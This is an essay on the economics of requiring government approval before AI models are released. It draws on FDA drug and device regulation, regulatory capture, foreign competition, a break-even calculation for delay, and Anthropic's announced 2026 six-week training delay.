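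Auditors from BP's other sites found many of the problems that later contributed to the explosion at Texas City, but the managers who had their reports did not fix the problems in time. In 2001 the auditors reported that some safety recommendations from 1993 were still open. In 2004 they found that 20 percent of open safety actions were overdue, and that the refinery's lack of engineering documents for many of its relief valves had been known for about ten years. Making the auditors independent would not have been enough to get these problems fixed. A law that requires AI audits should therefore send the results to a regulator that can set a deadline for each repair and check that the developer has made it.

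## Effects on innovation

Audits and inspections cost a company money, but it can usually keep working during them. Random safety inspections in California, for example, had no detectable effect on jobs. Requiring approval before release adds a delay, because nobody outside the company can use the product until the regulator decides. Critics of an "FDA for AI" think this delay would do enormous damage. In medicine, economists have been trying to measure the harm from such delays since the early 1970s.

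### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator with a veto can approve a product that turns out to be harmful or useless, and it can refuse or delay a product that would have done good. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing wrongful approvals increases wrongful refusals. More drug testing can reduce both errors, but patients have to wait for the results.

Wrongful approvals are much easier to see than wrongful delays. After the FDA approves a harmful drug, journalists can interview the people it injured. If the agency delays a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but their families usually never find out. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes these patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

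Politicians, like journalists, have tended to notice when the FDA approves a bad drug more than when it fails to approve a good one. In the 1970s, FDA head Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but he could find none in the FDA's history about a failure to approve one. The political scientist David Seidman, who quotes him in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), explains how such hearings could teach officials that delay was the safest course.

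An AI regulator might not have the same bias. A harmful drug often injures people soon enough for the officials who approved it to take the blame. But if lax approval of AI systems created a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, an official who served for four years would have only about a 0.4 percent chance of seeing one. Meanwhile, developers and their customers would complain about every delay, so the official might well be too lenient.

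### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The 1962 drug law made companies prove that new drugs worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) measured the law's effect by counting new chemical entities, drugs with a single chemical formula never sold before. An average of 41.5 entered the US market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

That comparison could mislead, because the number of new drugs a year had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman therefore estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. His model used the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, and it tracked the earlier rises and falls well. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed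 the whole gap between that prediction and the actual number to the law.

Losing those drugs hurt patients only if some of them would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a drug that did not work, but the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories after four years as after one, 8.3 percent. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, so the law had little waste to prevent. He estimated the net loss to patients at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs, not counting any effect on safety.

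*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) objected that the model considered only the demand for drugs and attributed everything it could not explain to regulation. Companies might also have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had made doctors and drug makers more careful. Better science had made safety tests more expensive, and that might have happened under any law.

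A comparison with Britain helps, because most of these changes would have affected both countries. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 13% more new chemical entities than Britain in 1960–61, but 48% fewer in 1966–71. Grabowski and his co-authors found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. The law probably caused a large part, but not all, of the American decline.

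Peltzman's claim that there was little waste is harder to accept. Doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works or causes harm, as happened later with Vioxx, so steady prescribing is weak evidence that a drug is good. The 1962 law also made the FDA review older drugs for effectiveness. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. Many were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman left out of his main calculation. Even among new chemical entities, when he read the American Medical Association's reviews harshly, he classed 8 of 80 from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70.

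### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared, drug by drug, what doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found that Britain had gained useful drugs sooner without much more harm from side effects. People called the American delay the "drug lag".

At a Senate hearing in 1973, an FDA official said that Americans were not missing any important drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this was nearly circular, since the FDA decided what was "known". The following year another official withdrew the claim. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block new ones.

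Some of the missing drugs were beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart conditions. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of American deaths a year. However, one of the two British beta blockers that Peltzman mentioned to the senators was practolol. By the mid-1970s doctors had found that it could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The FDA's caution kept both this harmful drug and good drugs of the same type from American patients.

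### How strict a trial should be

The FDA usually accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no effect will pass a trial by luck. The agency could tighten this standard, but more of the drugs that work would then fail unless companies ran larger trials.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the same approval standard makes sense for every disease. They used data on how much harm each disease does to weigh two errors. A wrongful approval exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while a wrongful refusal leaves them with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm to trial participants who receive an ineffective treatment, then looked for the trial size and approval threshold that would minimise the total expected harm.

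The table combines their figures for two diseases with later ones for pancreatic and prostate cancer from Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*

| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% to 1.5% |

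On these estimates, the usual 2.5 percent standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. Most pancreatic cancer patients will die soon without a better treatment, so missing a drug that works harms them far more than trying one that fails. The exact figures depend on how one values side effects and lost years of life, but the argument that one standard can't suit every disease seems sound.

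The same reasoning is hard to apply to AI because one model may both help a doctor treat a dying patient and help someone attack a power grid. People waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so wrongly refusing approval does less harm, which favours strictness. Wrongly approving a model could do anything from no harm to catastrophic harm, and regulators have no record like the one on disease to help them weigh that risk.

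### Waiting to be first

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data on high-risk medical devices and found that the first device of a new type took about 34 percent longer to approve than the first rival to follow. The extra time may have been justified, since the agency has more to learn about an unfamiliar device. But it took up 16 to 21 percent of the time the first maker could expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

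Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that Stern estimated this delay costs $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. Privately held companies with revenues under $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the truly new ones. Stern thinks the delay discourages small companies from going first, though they may also have less money for research.

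A frontier regulator would probably also take longest to review a model with new abilities, and later developers could reuse the tests developed for it, making it more attractive to be second. This is clearly a loss for medical devices, but it might have some benefit for frontier AI because developers would have less reason to rush.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The best evidence about lighter regulation comes from device types that the FDA moved to a lower-risk class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared them with similar types that the agency did not reclassify. In 12 cases, the FDA moved a type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, which let makers use the 510(k) route instead of full approval.

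Patents and submissions to the FDA increased by 140 to 337 percent relative to the comparison groups. Other inventors also cited the new patents more often, so companies were not just filing more trivial ones. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600 percent, though from a base of only about one per device type every ten years.

Serious injuries did not increase by a statistically significant amount. But the estimate for hospitalisations went up, and with only 12 cases the study could easily have missed a real increase.

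Rogers also studied lower-risk device types that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I, where most devices need no clearance. The number of companies filing their first patents rose by 72 percent, and the price of procedures that used the devices fell by 32 percent. Hospitalisations also fell, by 61 to 71 percent, which Rogers attributes to makers' greater exposure to lawsuits. In the 1990s courts often protected companies whose devices the FDA had cleared, and makers lost this protection when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose in court. A later round of deregulation did not change makers' exposure to lawsuits, and safety did not improve.

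This is good evidence that a regulator can drop approval for some products without harming anyone, but the FDA chose device types it already considered relatively safe. The results also varied with the age of the device type. After a move from Class III to Class II, the share of injury reports that were serious tended to rise for types less than about 30 years old and fall for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the cutoff was about 63 years.

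Widely used chatbots are about four years old, so the study gives little support for leaving frontier models unregulated. It supports an approval law that moves models into a less strictly regulated class as people gain experience with them. Lawsuits are also a weaker substitute for approval when the damage could bankrupt the developer.

### When approval creates a market

Approval can also help innovation by giving buyers confidence. George Akerlof explained the underlying problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. The same problem could arise with AI agents that manage hospital medicines. If half the agents on sale were worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and the other half were worth nothing, a hospital that couldn't tell them apart would pay at most $50,000 a year for one. If a good agent cost $70,000 a year to supply, its maker would leave the market, and hospitals would find only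 bad ones.

Now suppose a regulator rejects the bad agents, and its tests add $10,000 a year to the cost of each good one. Hospitals will pay up to $100,000 for an approved agent that costs $80,000 to supply, so its maker can sell it at a profit. In this example, requiring approval makes it possible to sell a better product.

Peltzman recognised that the 1962 law might have increased doctors' confidence in new drugs. If the increase had been large, doctors should have prescribed the new drugs that still reached the market more eagerly. Instead, new chemical entities' share of prescriptions in their categories a year after introduction fell from 8.3 percent before the law to 3.9 percent after it. This is evidence against a large gain in trust, though the thalidomide disaster and new limits on advertising could have hidden a smaller one. The growth that Rogers found after the FDA relaxed its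 rules also suggests that mature devices did not need full approval to attract buyers.

Approval seems most likely to create a market for AI in settings such as hospitals, where mistakes have serious consequences and buyers can't easily judge quality. It would do less for general chatbots, which huge numbers of people already use without approval.

### Delay across the whole economy

After Kevin Hassett compared AI models with drugs, Out of Control, a newsletter that had opposed AI licensing since 2023, replied that delaying a frontier model could be worse than delaying a medicine, because a model might speed up progress in every industry at once. A model might help doctors read scans, scientists find drugs and companies fix security flaws. The newsletter also contrasted the 10 to 15 years it typically takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months before many models are replaced.

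Ross Marchand makes a similar case against cautious officials in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 50 in 2024, about as many as a decade earlier, although the number of experimental drugs in testing had grown from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. This is weak evidence of excessive caution because trials take years and most drugs fail, so approvals would not rise quickly even if the FDA were very efficient.

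The argument about short-lived models is stronger, since a review as long as the FDA's ten months for a standard drug would be unreasonable for a product that lasts a year. But a shorter delay harms developers less than it seems, because if every model waits three months, its replacement does too, and each model still has its full time on the market. In medicine, by contrast, delay can use up a product's time under patent. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of patent protection for Europe's riskiest devices would increase development effort by about 13 percent.

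Users would still lose something, because they would always be three months behind what developers could offer. They would lose little if each new model were only slightly better than the last. If AI is improving very fast, the loss could be large, but new models would also be more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has tested.

### Small companies and capture

Critics also expect approval to favour large developers, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. Medical devices provide some support for this, because the stricter Class III rules apparently kept out many newcomers. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, companies with the least experience of its rules increased their submissions by about 850 percent, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50 percent, according to Rogers.

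Supporters reply that the law can exempt small developers. If tests cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would raise costs by 0.2 percent for a developer that spends $10 billion a year and by 50 percent for one that spends $40 million. Several AI laws and bills already impose their strictest requirements only on large developers.

Exemptions would protect most start-ups, but they could also leave out the company that most needs supervision. Unlike OSHA's chemical rule, a threshold based on revenue would exempt a small developer that had learned to build a very dangerous model cheaply. A threshold based on tested abilities would avoid this, but the small developer would then have to pay for the tests. Rogers suggests making small device companies carry liability insurance, and a similar rule for AI developers is one possible compromise. Insurers would then have a reason to check safety,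 though they would struggle to price the risk of a catastrophe.

An approval requirement would affect start-ups that build products on other companies' models even if the start-ups themselves were exempt, because they could not use a new model until the regulator approved its release.

Large companies might also influence the rules, leading to **regulatory capture**, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. A leading developer could press for tests that suit its own models, or for requirements that its rivals can't afford. The AI Now Institute favors the friction that approval would create because it would make companies examine their systems before release, but also lists capture among the main dangers.

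People have long disagreed about whether the FDA faces more pressure to approve drugs or to refuse them. When Senator Edward Kennedy asked the consumer advocate Ralph Nader whether companies and consumer groups pushed equally hard, Nader said the industry's influence was 1,000 times greater. The industry thought Congress made the FDA refuse too many drugs.

A 1992 law set deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews and introduced company fees to help pay for them. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues studied the deadlines' effects, using approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

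The FDA found mistakes in the study's data, and Carpenter corrected them but stood by the conclusion. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The study suggests that a law giving an AI regulator only a few weeks to decide could lead to careless approvals. Because it is about deadlines, it does not show that the fees bought favourable decisions.

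The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to publish the tests and the basis for each decision. It is a weaker reason to forgo formal approval, since large companies can also influence officials in private, and the White House dealt with Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 largely out of public view.

### Foreign competitors

Critics say the United States could lose its lead if American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese developers do not. The FDA requires approval for any drug sold in the United States, wherever its maker is based. Congress could do the same for AI services, so that the rules would not put American companies at a disadvantage at home. American developers could still lose customers abroad, and the government would struggle to stop people from downloading unapproved foreign models.

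Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that studies of the FDA should count the people who turn to untested treatments outside its control while they wait for it to approve a drug. An AI user waiting for a reviewed American model might likewise download a foreign model that nobody has reviewed. American companies would then lose business because of the delay, and that user would be no safer.

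How much of its lead the country would lose depends on whether the rule delays public release, training or internal use. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, and approval delays each public release by three months. Its lead in products falls to five months and stays there, because the same delay applies to every later model. Its lead in research may hardly change, since the developer can use the model internally while it waits. A rule that delayed training or internal use would threaten the research lead much more directly.

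Safety work can also protect an American developer's lead. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up immediately, so a month spent on better security could help the developer more than a month of faster research.

### What a disaster could do to innovation

Supporters of approval argue that a serious accident would hold AI back far more than testing would. Gene therapy is a possible precedent. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and many investors and researchers left the field. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017.

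The early treatments also had serious technical problems, so Gelsinger's death explains only part of the delay. The trial in which he died was already under FDA supervision, which complicates using the case as an argument for requiring approval. Still, the case shows how one accident can set back researchers who had nothing to do with it. Careful AI developers therefore have a commercial reason to want rules for careless ones.

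An AI disaster might not have the same effect. It could lead to bans on whole categories of model, but governments might decide that AI is too useful to give up. In any case, the disaster could do far more damage directly than through lost innovation.

### A break-even calculation

A delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than the value of what people give up by waiting. In a hypothetical case where a three-month delay costs the economy $30 billion ($10 billion a month) and the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the delay would have to reduce the probability of the disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

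$30 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.003

The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of the disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points. A review that lowered the probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would justify the delay, but one that lowered it from 0.2 percent to zero would not.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the original probability, so a critic and a supporter could agree on both dollar figures and still reach opposite conclusions. The table shows the longest worthwhile delay, assuming the review removes the whole risk.

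| Probability of the disaster without a review | Average loss | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | About 43 minutes |

Nobody can measure this probability well. A developer's clean test record might be consistent with every row of the table. The regulator would also have to estimate how much of the risk its review removed, which depends on how good its testers are and whether the developer fixes what they find. Review could even increase the risk, for instance if the delay kept a model from people who would have used it to repair a hospital's computers before an attack.

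Measuring the loss in dollars also leaves out the extra weight many people give to a single large disaster and to irreversible losses. Both are reasons to accept a longer delay than the table shows, but neither determines how much longer.

Shortening the delay is easier than settling the probability. If the regulator needed only half a month, the break-even reduction would fall from 0.3 to 0.05 percentage points, and people who disagreed about the risk might still agree that the review was worthwhile. Companies tested the COVID-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of people but saved time by overlapping stages of the work and starting to manufacture before they had the final results. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approvals of 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for both health and the economy. Developers and regulators could similarly save time by agreeing on tests for a model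 before its training ends.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable.

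In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors can keep training. A compulsory delay for every developer would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by more, but it would also postpone more of the benefits.

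If useful capabilities also arrive only two or three days later, the delay would cost the public about $1 billion or less at the invented rate of $10 billion a month. To justify that cost, the delay would need to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by only about 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic may lose much more if customers move to its competitors.

Two or three extra days would give governments and other companies almost no time to prepare, so the value of the delay depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. The public could gain a lot while giving up little if Anthropic makes its models' weights much harder to steal, but gains very little if it starts the same training run in January with the same weaknesses.
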